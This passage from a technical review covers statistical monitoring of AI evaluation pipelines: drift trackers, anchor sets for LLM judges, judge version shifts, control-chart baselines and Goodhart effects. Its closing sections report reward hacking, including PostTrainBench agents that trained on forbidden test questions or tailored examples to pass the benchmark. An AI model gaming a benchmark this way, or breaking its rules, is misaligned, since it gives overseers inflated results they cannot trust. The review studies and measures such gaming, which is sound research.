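Outsiders also track whether Claude is getting worse. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes MarginLab, a public tracker that runs Claude Code on 50 software tasks a day from the SWE-Bench-Pro benchmark. It runs the tool as users do, so its results can reflect faults in the surrounding software as well as in the model. But with 50 tasks, the pass rate must change by about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The threshold falls to 4.8 points for a week's 350 tasks and 2.3 points for 1,400 tasks.

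The daily figure is about what the binomial formula gives for a pass rate near 50%. Even a true drop of 13.8 points would cross that threshold on only half of days, since chance raises the measured rate as often as it lowers it. If nothing changes, a daily test at the 5% level still raises a false alarm about once every 20 days.

To detect a drop of size d with 80% probability, the drop must exceed the threshold of 1.96 standard errors by another 0.84. With a known baseline pass rate p, the number of task runs is therefore

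n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d².

For p = 0.5 and d = 0.03, this gives about 2,200 runs, or 44 days at 50 tasks a day. The instruction to write less was in place for only four days. In that time the tracker would have run 200 tasks and had about a 14% chance of detecting a three-point drop. A CUSUM chart designed for a shift of this size would also be too slow, taking 39 days on average with about the same false-alarm rate as the CUSUM in the second section.

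The number of runs needed depends on several assumptions. If the team has no long baseline and compares two fresh samples, each sample needs about 4,400 runs. If the team repeats the same tasks, and differences in their difficulty account for half of the binomial variance, it needs about 1,100 runs. Anthropic doesn't say whether its 3% means percentage points. If it means 3% of a 50% pass rate, the drop is 1.5 points, and detecting it takes about 8,700 runs, four times as many as a 3-point drop. Detecting the 0.16-point fall from the early routing bug, at a pass rate of 80%, would take about 490,000 runs.

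At two or three dollars per task, running 2,200 tasks costs $4,400 to $6,600. That is affordable before a release but expensive as a daily check. Small trackers are therefore useful for finding sudden breakage, but a flat line on one is only weak evidence against a loss of a few points.

### Frozen answers as a check on the judge

SWE-Bench-Pro uses programs to test whether code works, so its scores don't depend on a judge's opinion. For the many evaluations that do, Li proposes a monitor that tries to tell a decline in the model from a change in the judge. The monitor uses an *anchor set*, a control set with frozen human labels.

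A cheap judge scores every output, and a stronger, more expensive judge scores a random sample. The strong judge's scores correct the cheap judge's, much as the human audit corrected the labeller in the previous section. A separate e-process for each combination of topic and scoring criterion bets that quality has fallen more than 0.05 below its healthy level, on a scale from 0 to 1. Five criteria and six topics make 30 bets. To keep the total chance of a false alarm below 10%, each bet must grow its starting stake 300-fold before it raises an alarm.

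Meanwhile, at regular intervals, the strong judge re-scores one randomly chosen anchor. Li calculates

g = (judge's current score − human score + 1) / 2,

which lies between 0 and 1. A second set of e-processes bets that the average of g has moved from its baseline, g₀. The bet that the judge has become stricter multiplies the money by

1 + λ(g₀ − g),

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the new score arrives. Suppose g₀ is 0.5, the human score for an anchor is 0.75 and the judge now gives it 0.5. Then g is 0.375, and a bet of λ = 1 multiplies the money by 1.125. With five criteria and two directions, the alarm threshold is 100, which 40 such results in a row would reach.

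A decline in the product cannot affect the anchors, because Li stored their text before monitoring began and the product never replaces it. The human scores are also fixed, so the current judge is the only part of g that can change. Apart from false alarms, an anchor alarm therefore means that the judge has changed. An alarm on the main monitor doesn't prove that the product has declined, because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of new outputs.

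This is why Li's monitor waits before it blames the product. The verdict depends on which alarm comes first and on a waiting window of W outputs:

- If the anchors raise an alarm first, or within W outputs after the main monitor, the verdict is that the judge changed.
- If the main monitor raises an alarm and W more outputs pass without an anchor alarm, the verdict is that the product got worse.
- If neither raises an alarm, there is no verdict.

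The human scores appear in both the baseline and the new average of g, so they cancel out, and the change in that average is half the change in the judge's average score. A team could therefore detect a change without human labels by comparing the judge's new scores with the judge's old scores on the same anchors, which would often be less noisy. The team needs the human labels to find out whether the new judge is better or worse than the old one.

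### How well the attribution worked

Li tested the monitor on two public datasets, HelpSteer2, which contains assistants' answers, and TL;DR, which contains summaries of online posts. Each has about 1,500 items with human ratings. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with a change after item 300, and Li repeated every condition with 60 random seeds. The main configuration used the strong judge on 30% of items and re-scored one of 200 anchors after every fifth item.

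Li used two real judge changes and an artificial drop of 0.25. The first real change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient, by at most 0.07 on any criterion. The second kept the same model but used a new prompt with the instruction to choose the lower of two adjacent scores when in doubt. Scores fell by up to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and 0.23 on TL;DR.

| Test | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
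|---|---|---|
| New model version: runs with the change detected | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt, W = 50: correct verdicts | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt, W = 300: correct verdicts | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Artificial drop, too few anchors: product blamed | 98 of 120 | 112 of 120 |
| Worse product, same judge: product blamed | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| No change at all: judge blamed | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |

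When the judge changed to a new model version, the monitor never wrongly reported a product decline, but this was an easy test because the new judge gave higher scores and the main monitor detects only falling ones. The stricter prompt was a harder test because it lowered scores, which pushed the main monitor towards a false verdict. Lengthening the window from 50 to 300 items corrected most of the wrong verdicts on HelpSteer2. The longer window detected just as many real product declines but took longer to confirm them. The labeller in the previous section handles 100,000 solutions a week, so 300 items would take it about half an hour.

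The "too few anchors" row used 50 anchors and re-scored one after every twentieth item. The main monitor then usually raised its alarm about 300 items before the anchors did, so the drop was attributed to the product. On HelpSteer2, detecting the artificial drop took 120 items (24 anchor scorings) with frequent anchors and 420 items (21 scorings) with infrequent ones. The delay therefore came almost entirely from how seldom the judge re-scored an anchor. A larger anchor set is still useful because it covers more kinds of output.

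Smaller changes take more anchor scorings to detect. On HelpSteer2, the median number needed was 74 for the stricter prompt and 100 for the new model version. A pipeline that works in batches could avoid the race if the judge scored all 200 anchors before each batch of 10,000 new outputs. The pipeline would then usually detect such a change before scoring any of those outputs, unless the judge changed during the batch.

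Li also compared the anchor e-process with two older tests on the same anchor scores. The repeated z-test from the second section raised false alarms on 75% of drift-free HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of drift-free TL;DR streams. The Page–Hinkley test, a relative of the CUSUM, raised false alarms on only 8% and 3% respectively, but it detected the new model version in only 8% and 40% of runs. These results are weaker evidence against the CUSUM than they appear, because the change came early in the stream, before a long healthy period could slow the e-process.

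The success rates are better evidence about the monitor than about judge changes in general, because the 60 runs per condition drew different samples from the same items and tested the same few changes. Li also stored every judge's scores in advance, so an unchanged judge always gave an anchor the same score. In practice, a judge's scores vary between calls, which makes the baseline slightly uncertain and could eventually cause false alarms. Scoring each anchor several times at the start and leaving a small margin around the baseline would reduce this risk.

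Half of the 120 runs with the stricter prompt also contained a real decline in the product. Li still counts "judge" as the correct verdict for these runs, because a changed judge makes the main alarm untrustworthy. But a team that took this verdict to mean the product was fine would have missed the decline, so teams need to re-evaluate the product after dealing with the judge. A verdict against the product does not prove that the product declined, since a change in the cases can also lower scores.

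### The cost of anchors and the labels they depend on

The main configuration cost about 0.64 times as much as having the strong judge score everything. The cheap judge contributed 0.125, the sample of strong scores 0.30 and the anchors 0.20. At Li's prices, the strong judge would cost $1,560 for a million items and the monitor about $1,000. A cheaper configuration cost 0.21 times the full price, or about $330, but missed most product declines. These figures exclude the cost of human labels. The anchors could also cost less, because a pipeline with a million items could re-score them much less often and still collect the roughly 100 scores that the new model version required. Log-probability tracking costs far less, and an alarm from it is a good reason to run the anchors early.

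The method assumes that the human labels remain valid. If reviewers change their standard, as in the previous section, a judge that correctly follows the new standard can set off the anchor alarm. Li recommends re-labelling the anchors from time to time. This also requires a new baseline, because the new labels would otherwise change g.

Li's anchors also form a single pool, not divided by topic. If a new judge grades only code more harshly, and a tenth of the anchors contain code, a drop of 0.2 on those anchors lowers the overall average by 0.02. Tracking each topic separately would make such a change easier to see, but each topic would have fewer anchors, and the stricter thresholds this requires would delay detection of a general change.

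### Judge updates that an average can hide

A judge's average score can also stay level when it starts to prefer different outputs. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same 348 machine-learning research proposals. They used 48 as anchors, some chosen because they were clearly sound or clearly flawed, and the other 300 to check whether the anchor results were representative.

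A judge can change in at least three ways. Its scores can all move up or down together. It can weigh the criteria differently, for example by caring more about novelty and less about evidence, so that some proposals change rank. Or it can stop using most of the scale and give nearly everything the same score. Adding or subtracting a constant corrects a uniform shift. A formula that uses only the old score cannot correct a change in rank, because two proposals with the same old score may now receive different ones.

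| Update | Shift on anchors | Shift on other proposals | Share of the top 30% replaced | Same share when one version scores twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | about 25% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% | about 4% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | about 45% |

The shifts are in standard deviations of the scores, and the last column averages the two versions. Two of the three judges became more lenient, although people often assume that newer judges are stricter.

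A monitor that tracks only the mean score might never have flagged the update to the Gemma judge, because the mean shift outside the anchors was too small to distinguish from zero. Yet the update replaced 39% of the top proposals, compared with about 4% when the same version scored the proposals twice. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. It also separated sound anchors from flawed ones much better than the old version did, so the update probably improved the judge.

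With the new Mistral version, 93% of the proposals received the same score, so a pipeline that selects the top 30% would mostly be choosing among ties. This collapse was real, but the 59% turnover in selected proposals overstates the effect of the update, because the old version was so inconsistent that rescoring the proposals with it changed about 45% of the selection. The new judge still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal and listed more defects in flawed ones, so someone who read only the explanations could have thought it was working well.

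Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning partly restored the spread of Mistral's scores. The collapse also didn't occur when the same model judged 48 code reviews. A team therefore can't rely on someone else's test of a new judge. It has to score anchors from its own task with its own prompt.

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls before a new version of the judge goes into use. The audit first checks whether more than half of the scores have the same value, or whether the judge barely separates sound proposals from flawed ones. It then compares the old and new rankings, allowing for how much each version disagrees with itself. Finally, it checks whether more than 10% of the anchors have moved across the threshold for acceptance. Zhang and Yang chose these limits after seeing some of the data, but kept them fixed for two later tests on commercial models.

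In one of those tests, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and 12.5% of the accept-or-reject decisions changed. The audit recommended adjusting the scale. On the larger set of proposals, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations and 33% of the decisions changed, so the anchors had underestimated the change. Adjusting the scores with a curve fitted to the anchors reduced the share of changed decisions from 33% to 19%. With Gemma, the anchors overestimated the shift. An audit of this size can identify the kind of change, but measuring its effect on a pipeline also requires a few hundred ordinary outputs.

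### Edits to the judge's prompt

The team itself often changes the judge by editing its prompt. In the case described in the first section, three versions of a judge's prompt gave the same eight stored outputs mean scores of 0, 8 and 10. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* also reports that the judge marked all eight outputs as breaking the required structure with the first prompt, and none with the other two. So the jump from 0 to 8 came largely from a change in what the judge counted as a valid answer.

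The study recommends keeping the judge version fixed, recording it with every score and never averaging scores from different versions. It also recommends testing a prompt edit on a small share of the work first and agreeing in advance when to reverse it. Comparing versions takes little effort if outputs are stored. Eight stored outputs were enough to reveal a jump of eight points, but detecting a shift of a few tenths of a point would take hundreds.

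A prompt that suits one judge model can make another much less accurate. Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, describe a system at the American retailer Target in which a language model scores product recommendations from 1 to 10. They changed the prompt's scoring instructions and response format to suit OpenAI's o3, then tried the new prompt with other judges. They measured how often each judge scored a poor recommendation lower than a good one, counting ties as half, so guessing would achieve 50%.

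| Judge | Original prompt | Prompt tuned for o3 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 84% | 53% |

The tuned prompt made even o3 slightly worse on this measure. Target used it anyway because it produced answers that were easier for software to read and fewer alerts, including fewer false alerts on the most common type of recommendation. With the same prompt, GPT-5 lost nearly all of its ability to tell good from bad. A team that replaces its judge but keeps the prompt therefore has a new evaluator, and should test the combination on anchors before using its scores.

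### Comparing a score with its own recent past

Nesen and colleagues also list a silent change of judge as one of the main risks to their system. Every four hours, the system compares its average score with the average of the past seven days and warns if it has fallen by 1.5 points. To detect gradual decline, it also compares the seven-day average with a 30-day average and warns if the seven-day average is at least a point lower. Similar rules apply to the share of recommendations that score badly.

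These windows can miss a substantial drop because the baseline moves with the score. If the judge suddenly becomes one point stricter, the change is too small to trigger the first rule. After a week, the seven-day average has fallen by one point, but the 30-day average includes the same week and has fallen by 7/30, or 0.23 points. The difference peaks at 0.77 points, then shrinks as the old scores drop out of the longer window. Based on the average score alone, the system would never warn about a sudden fall of less than about 1.3 points.

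A slow decline is even easier to miss. The midpoint of the seven-day window is 3.5 days back and that of the 30-day window is 15 days back, so during a steady decline the two averages differ by the amount scores fall in 11.5 days. Scores would have to fall about 2.6 points a month for the averages to differ by one point. If scores fell one point a month, the difference would stay at 0.38, and the average could drop from 8 to 3 in five months without triggering a warning under either rule.

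Nesen and colleagues chose the thresholds by judgement and haven't yet measured how quickly these thresholds detect real changes. They intend the rules to supplement regular re-scoring of a fixed set, which can detect even a slow change in the judge because the baseline stays the same.

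## When the process is meant to change

A fuse factory is meant to make the same fuse every day, but the developer of a training pipeline keeps changing the tasks, the generator and the judge to make next month's model better than this month's. These changes violate several of the assumptions behind control charts. Developers can correct for each violation, but every correction has a drawback, usually slower detection or a need for more data.

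### Checks that are not independent

Suppose the developer charts the average judge score of every 100 consecutive exercises. The generator tends to write several exercises on one topic before it moves to another, so a high score often follows a high score. The simplest model of this is a *first-order autoregressive series*, in which each score's deviation from the mean is a fraction φ of the previous deviation plus fresh noise. Neighbouring scores then have a correlation of φ, and for long blocks

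variance of the average ≈ (σ²/n) × (1 + φ)/(1 − φ),

where σ is the standard deviation of a single score and n is the block size.

If φ is 0.5, the variance is three times what it would be for independent scores, and the standard deviation is 1.7 times as large. Limits that the developer set at three standard deviations, assuming independence, are actually at about 1.7 standard deviations. They produce false alarms on about one in 12 blocks instead of one in 370.

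The developer can fix this by setting the limits from the measured spread of the block averages. But with these wider limits, a block of 100 scores is only as informative as about 33 independent ones, so changes take longer to detect. *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Shewhart-RZ Control Chart* (2021) calculates this delay for a chart of the ratio between two measurements, with limits that keep false alarms 200 checks apart on average. With five measurements per check, detecting a 10% change in the ratio took about 11 checks at an autocorrelation of 0.1 and 48 at 0.7. The developer can avoid much of this delay by drawing the 100 exercises at random from the whole batch, because they are then rarely neighbours. This requires waiting until the batch is finished.

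Successive daily checks can also depend on each other, for example if a provider's servers give worse answers when they are busy. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) asked a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours for nearly three months. They found no lasting trend, but attributed 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages to daily and weekly cycles. The evidence for these cycles is weak, because they tested 88 frequencies at the 5% level and six passed, when about four would pass by chance. Their figures also imply that the averages had a standard deviation of 0.083, close to the 0.082 expected from ten independent answers. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran GPT-4.1 on a data-analysis task over five days and found faster responses at the weekend but fairly stable results.

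A team that suspects a cycle can run its control set at the same hour each day, which removes the effect of a daily cycle but not of a weekly one. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend spreading the measurements evenly over a full week, but then a fault that begins on Monday may not show clearly until Sunday.

### Baselines from too few runs

Every intended upgrade requires a new baseline, so a pipeline that changes often has short baselines. If the developer estimates the mean from 50 mornings, the estimate has a standard error of 1/√50, or 0.14 standard deviations. An error of this size matters because the CUSUM chart from the second section subtracts an allowance of only 0.5 at each check. If the estimated mean is 0.14 too high, healthy scores look slightly low on average, and the average time between false alarms drops from 931 checks to about 300. If it is 0.14 too low, false alarms come about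 every 3,300 checks, but detecting a fall of one standard deviation takes 13 checks instead of 10.

Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, simulated this problem for a CUSUM chart designed to average 100 checks between false alarms. With a baseline of 50 observations, more than a fifth of the charts had a true average below 50. Choosing a threshold that gives an average of 100 across all possible baselines doesn't help a team that has only one baseline, because a few very long run lengths pull that average up.

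Gandy and Kvaløy raise the threshold by an amount that depends on how wrong the baseline could be. The developer treats the 50 real observations as the whole population and draws many artificial baselines of 50 from them, with repeats allowed. For each one, a program compares the threshold calculated from the artificial baseline with the threshold that would have been needed. The developer then raises the real threshold by enough to cover the shortfall in 90% of these cases. In the simulations, about 90% of the adjusted charts reached the intended 100 checks, and they detected real shifts only slightly later.

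The damage is smaller if the chart won't run for long. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) examines charts for short production runs with a target run length of 30. A baseline of 25 groups of measurements gave run lengths of roughly 24 to 31. The paper still recommends at least 100 groups if the target must be met.

A developer can also collect 50 baseline runs in a single afternoon. These runs give a good estimate of the randomness in the model's answers, but they miss anything that varies from day to day, such as server load, so the limits may still be too narrow.

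### When the mix of tasks changes

The first section showed how a pooled pass rate can fall because the batch contains more hard tasks, although the model does as well as before on each type. It is more dangerous when the pooled rate stays the same although the model has become worse on one type. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 95% pass rate, and half are hard, with a 55% pass rate, which gives 75% overall. If the share of easy tasks then rises to 70% and the pass rate on hard ones falls to 28%, the overall rate is still 75%, and a chart of it doesn't show the drop on hard tasks.

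The developer can chart each type separately or weight the types by their baseline proportions. The weighted pass rate becomes imprecise when a type becomes rare. With the original pass rates and a batch of 1,000 tasks, half of them hard as in the baseline, its standard error is about 1.2 percentage points. If only 30 of the tasks are hard, those 30 still get half the weight, and the standard error rises to 4.6 points.

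If tasks differ in many ways at once, a *risk-adjusted chart* may work better. Hospitals use such charts because a surgeon who takes sicker patients will lose more of them. The developer fits a model that predicts each result from the task's features, such as its topic and length, and the CUSUM adds up the shortfalls from these predictions:

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + expected result − actual result − k).

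A harder batch also lowers the expected results, so it doesn't set off an alarm by itself. The prediction model is fitted to limited baseline data, which adds another source of error to the limits. Gandy and Kvaløy applied their threshold adjustment to a chart that uses such a model and found that it worked about as well as it did for the simple chart. But no adjustment helps with a new type of task, because the baseline has no results for predicting its pass rate.

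### Separating new inputs from a changed relationship

A chart of prediction errors can miss a change if the errors cancel out. Suppose a straight line predicts a score from the length of a solution, and the true relationship becomes flatter. The line now predicts scores that are too high for long solutions and too low for short ones, so the average error may stay at zero.

Charts of a model's *score vector* can detect this. (This "score" is unrelated to a judge's marks.) For each new observation, the score vector lists how the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, would change with a small change in each of the model's parameters. For the straight line, it has two parts, one proportional to the error and the other to the error multiplied by the length. When the line becomes flatter, the second part no longer averages zero. If the model is correct, both averages stay at zero when only the mix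 of inputs changes.

Wu and Apley combine these vectors in a multivariate EWMA chart and set its limits with a *nested bootstrap*. An outer loop repeatedly resamples the training data and refits the model to each resample. Each resample leaves out about 37% of the observations, which serve as future data. An inner loop draws artificial streams from these left-out observations and runs the chart on each stream. The limit is the value exceeded by only one in 1,000 of the resulting statistics, after a correction for the small number of left-out observations.

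In the first experiment, Wu and Apley fitted a line to 2,000 points and then, after 200 new observations, switched the data to an even mixture of that line and a flatter one. In a typical run, the chart raised an alarm 58 observations after the change began. With no change, the false-alarm rate stayed near the target of 0.001, while an older way of setting the chart's limits gave a rate over 0.06. In a second experiment, a neural network predicted the energy of two connected masses, and the older limits gave a false-alarm rate nearly 100 times the target when there was little noise.

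The method needs the correct label for every new observation and a model whose gradients the team can compute. It could monitor a small labeller that the developer trained, but not a rented model that returns only text. The team must also refit the model many times (100 in the first experiment), though these fits can run in parallel.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) allows for a change in the inputs. It ranks each new prediction error among errors from a calibration set. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so a sceptic who bets on unusual ranks cannot expect to make money, as with the e-process in the second section. A new mix of inputs would normally make some ranks more likely than others. WATCH therefore trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and gives more weight to calibration errors from inputs that resemble the new ones. If only the mix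 has changed and the weights are accurate, every rank is again equally likely.

A second test, run only on the inputs, determines when reweighting should begin and helps diagnose alarms. If both tests raise an alarm, the inputs have probably shifted too far for reweighting to work. If only the main test does, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

Prinster and colleagues tried this on medical-spending data with a harmless change in the mix of people. The ordinary test raised alarms, but the reweighted one didn't. On photographs, WATCH raised no alarm for mild and moderate changes in brightness, but did at the most severe level. When the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed, WATCH took an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations to detect it on three datasets. A method that tracked how often predictions missed their stated range took 537, 603 and 803,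 with the same limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. When Prinster and colleagues instead set both methods to a long average run length, the difference nearly disappeared on two of the datasets.

The first four versions of the paper left an assumption out of the main theorem. Prinster and colleagues have since added it, with a counterexample to the original statement, and the assumption holds for the kind of change they tested. A greater concern for a training pipeline is that WATCH adapts to any input change it can model. If the generator slowly stops writing hard exercises, the weights may adjust for the change and the main test may not raise an alarm, although the developer would want to know.

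### Control sets that have become too easy

As a pipeline improves its model, its control sets become too easy. Once the model passes every task in a set, the set can't show further improvement, and its score barely changes if the model gets slightly worse.

If a decline cuts the odds of passing each task by 18%, a 50% pass rate falls to 45%, but a 99% pass rate falls only to 98.8%. In a set of 400 tasks with a 50% pass rate, the expected number of failures rises from 200 to 220, an increase of two standard deviations. In a set of 400 with a 99% pass rate, it rises from 4 to 4.9, less than half a standard deviation. The easier set would need about 8,000 tasks to show the decline as clearly.

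Rare failures also make the baseline harder to estimate. *The Unconditional Performance of Control Charts for Zero-Inflated Processes with Estimated Parameters* (2024) studies control charts for counts that are mostly zero. Such a chart may need more than 5,000 baseline observations before it behaves as designed, although the paper provides adjusted limits for shorter baselines.

The fix is to add harder tasks, ideally ones that the current model passes about half the time. In the 400-task control set from the second section, most of the sensitivity to small declines came from the 80 tasks that the model passed half the time. Tschisgale and Wulff ran pilot tests to find a question that GPT-4o would neither solve nor fail almost every time. Tasks that the model always fails are also worth keeping, because they can show later improvement.

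New tasks take expert time, and their scores can't be compared with the old ones: a 60% pass rate on the new set doesn't mean the model got worse than when it passed 98% of the old set. The developer can connect the two sets of scores by running both sets on the same model for a few weeks before relying on the new one. The old set can still detect sudden breakage, since a pass rate of 99% leaves plenty of room for a large drop.

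### Baselines that move with the process

Comparing each run with the average of the previous 20 avoids repeated resets, but the baseline then adapts to every upgrade within 20 runs without anyone deciding that it should.

But such a comparison can miss a slow decline, as Target's moving windows could in the previous section. If the process mean falls by 0.02 standard deviations per run, the latest run averages only 0.21 standard deviations below the mean of the previous 20, however long the decline lasts. With limits at three standard deviations of the difference, the alarm rate rises from 0.27% to about 0.33% per check. Over 500 runs, the chart would raise one or two alarms, about as many as with no decline, while the process mean falls by 10 standard deviations. If one standard deviation is 1.1 percentage points, as in the 400-task example, that fall takes the pass rate from 80% to 69%.

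A CUSUM with a fixed baseline would usually detect this decline within about 50 runs. But it also flags every intended upgrade as a fault. If a new model lifts the pass rate from 80% to 86%, the chart for rises alarms and keeps alarming until someone changes the baseline. The chart for falls becomes almost useless, because the rate could fall from 86% to 82% and still be above the old mean.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, compared both choices in simulations of a company that keeps submitting new versions of a diagnostic model. They measured *sensitivity*, the share of sick patients that the model identifies, and *specificity*, the share of healthy patients that it clears. A new version was acceptable if it was better on one measure and at most five percentage points worse on the other.

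In one simulation, each new version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from version to version. Each step was acceptable on its own, but every two steps lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Both measures fell well below their starting values under a policy that compared each version only with the last approved one. Drug researchers call this *bio-creep*, and it resembles what happens when successive reagent lots each pass their comparison.

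In another simulation, the submitted versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. This time a policy that compared each version with the original did worst, because it approved almost anything once the models were well above their starting point. Comparing each version with the last approved one gave the best average performance.

Feng and colleagues propose comparing each candidate with every previously approved version, from oldest to newest, and rejecting it at the first failed comparison. They also limit the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time. This prevented bio-creep in the first simulation and kept performance mostly rising in the second, though the stricter tests approved good versions less readily than the simple comparison with the last approved version. The policy also needs old versions that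 still run and new labelled data to test them on, and its guarantee assumes a stable patient population. The follow-up paper *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) describes that assumption as unlikely to hold over long periods.

A pipeline can use the same idea without running every old model each morning. The developer keeps the baseline fixed between upgrades, so that slow decline remains visible, and records a new one only after someone has approved the upgrade. Before approval, the candidate's results on the control set have to be acceptable compared with the stored results of all earlier approved versions. If the control set has changed since those results were stored, the developer has to run the old versions on the new tasks or rely on the tasks that both sets share.

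How well such resets work in practice is less certain. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) found that even manufacturing has fewer prospective tests of how to recheck a baseline than mathematical models of monitoring. The review was not exhaustive, so it cannot show that such tests don't exist.

### Learning what to measure

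Updates to a generator can change its text in ways that nobody thought to chart, as happened with the goblins. The betting method of Zhou and colleagues, from the second section, searches for such changes while it monitors the text. A language model lists key phrases from each past item, and a program groups the phrases and estimates when some groups became more or less common. The language model then turns these groups into yes-or-no questions, and a classifier uses the answers to distinguish items before the suspected change from items after it.

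The bet's return is the classifier's output for the next item minus its average output on a calibration set from before monitoring began. If nothing has changed, this difference should average about zero. In the experiments, a calibration set of only 30 items was enough to control false alarms. The program must choose its questions without access to those items. Otherwise, it could pick a question on which they happen to be unusual and win money when nothing has changed.

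In a stream of restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned the atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%. The language model found the right question and detected the change faster than the fixed measures, including one that used example texts about atmosphere. It was slightly slower than a measure built from the true difference between the two sets of reviews. In bird photographs, the fastest way to detect an increase in yellow bills or white crowns was to average the language-model bets with bets based on embeddings. These changes were all large, so the experiments don't show how long it would take to detect a subtle one.

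Zhou and colleagues also tested the method on AI-written drafts of clinical notes at a San Francisco hospital, and on doctors' edits to them, before and after a known model update. Embeddings detected this broader change sooner than the yes-or-no questions did, but the questions were more useful to the staff. The answers showed that doctors restructured the drafts less often and removed less unnecessary text after the update.

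The false-alarm guarantee is exact only as the calibration set grows without limit, and it assumes independent items. The language model that answers the questions must also stay the same. If its provider updates it, the answers can change even if the text hasn't, so the developer needs a control set for the monitor as well.

### Deciding which changes are wanted

Many of the doctors who used the clinical notes said the update was an improvement. The alarm was still correct, because the text had changed. The same statistic would have crossed the same threshold if the drafts had become worse.

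Feng and colleagues' acceptance rule also depends on a margin that can't be determined from the data. Suppose a new version raises sensitivity by two points and lowers specificity by four. It is acceptable with a margin of five points but not with a margin of three. The right margin depends on how much harm a missed illness does compared with a false alarm, and more test data would only make the estimates of the two changes more precise.

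An upgrade might make solutions shorter, raise the pass rate on recursion tasks and slightly lower it on security tasks. Before running the upgrade, the team can write down which measures should change, in which direction and by how much, and which must stay the same. It might expect a rise of three to six points on recursion and allow a fall of at most one point on security. A five-point rise on recursion would then need no investigation, but a 15-point rise would, because the answers may have leaked. The team should set these margins before it sees the results, so that nobody can choose them to let a favourite candidate pass.

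## When the outputs adapt to the check

Unlike a machine part measured with a gauge, a model trained on a score changes in response to the measurement. Training reinforces whatever behavior raises the score, including behavior that scores well only because the judge made a mistake. This can lead to *reward hacking*, in which the model scores well without doing what the developer wanted the score to measure. A chart used only to detect falling scores will miss reward hacking, which makes scores rise.

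### How much of a higher score is real

Suppose a judge's score S is the sum of a solution's quality Q, the mark that careful experts would give, and an error E:

S = Q + E.

Assume that Q and E are independent and normally distributed. The expected quality at a given score then lies on a straight line with slope cov(Q, S) / var(S). Because E is independent of Q, cov(Q, S) equals var(Q), and var(S) equals var(Q) + var(E). Choosing solutions with higher scores therefore gives

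expected rise in quality = rise in score × var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(E)).

If the two variances are equal, only half of the rise is real.

Suppose the generator writes 16 solutions to each exercise and the pipeline keeps the one with the highest score. Quality and the judge's error each have a standard deviation of one point, so the score has a standard deviation of 1.41. The best of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, or 2.5 points. If the average score was 6, the chart now shows 8.5, but experts would give the selected solutions only 7.25. The judge is right on average across all the solutions but overrates the selected ones by 1.25 points.

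Re-scoring an anchor set would not reveal this, because the judge hasn't changed. Experts could find it by marking 50 of the selected solutions, since the standard error of the gap would be at most about 0.14 points.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) derives the same split and notes that under these assumptions quality should never fall as the score rises. Quality sometimes did fall in its experiments, so at least one assumption must have been wrong.

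One possibility is that the error depends on quality. The slope is then

(var(Q) + cov(Q, E)) / (var(Q) + var(E) + 2 cov(Q, E)).

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves that, when quality (Q) and the score's error (E) are normally distributed, raising the score still raises quality as long as Q varies more than E. If E varies more, quality can fall as the score rises. This can happen when a judge gives long solutions higher scores and the long ones tend to be worse. With var(Q) = 1, var(E) = 4 and a correlation of −0.75 between them, the slope of quality against score is −0.25, so quality falls by one point on average for every four points gained on the score.

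Errors may also be far from normally distributed. If one solution in 1,000 exploits a faulty test and outscores every honest solution, an audit of 400 random solutions has a two-in-three chance of including no exploits. The chance that the top-scoring solution is an exploit rises from 1.6% among 16 solutions to 63% among 1,000. A judge's accuracy on ordinary outputs is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on outputs selected for high scores.

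### Reward hacking by agents that train models

Some agents now run the training. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a base model and ten hours on one GPU to improve the model's score on a benchmark. The rules forbade training on the benchmark's test questions or submitting a different model. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the base models' developers had trained to follow instructions.

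A language model then audited each run's code and data. In an extended round of tests, it flagged 23 cases of contamination by five agents. Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of them, in 84 runs. Some agents had loaded the test questions as training data, and others had written training examples to match the questions their model got wrong. Without the audit, the flagged runs would have looked like successful training. Rank and colleagues gave them the base model's score.

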